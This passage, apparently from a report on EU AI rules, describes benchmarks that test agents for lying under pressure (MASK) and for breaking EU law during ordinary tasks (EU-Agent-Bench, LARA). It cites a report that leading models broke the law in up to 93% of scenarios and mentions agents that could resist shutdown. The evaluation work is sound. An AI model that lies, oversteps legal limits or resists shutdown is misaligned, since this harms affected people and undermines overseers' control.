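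A test for one narrow component of these risks is easier to build. MASK tests for lying under pressure, and two other public tests cover breaking the law, which the Code lists as a possible source of systemic risk. *EU-Agent-Bench* gives an agent harmless requests that it can fulfil legally or illegally, then compares its actions with a rubric based on EU legislation. It also tests whether including the relevant law in the agent's instructions improves compliance.

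The second test, LARA, comes from the Amsterdam nonprofit Aithos and was in the news in June 2026. It gives agents realistic tasks that could trigger legal duties. Willing (2026) reported in *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* that leading models routinely failed. An agent that breaks data-protection law during an ordinary task has overstepped a limit on its behaviour, which is relevant to control. But it may not know the law, and an agent that obeyed every law in the test could still resist being shut down.
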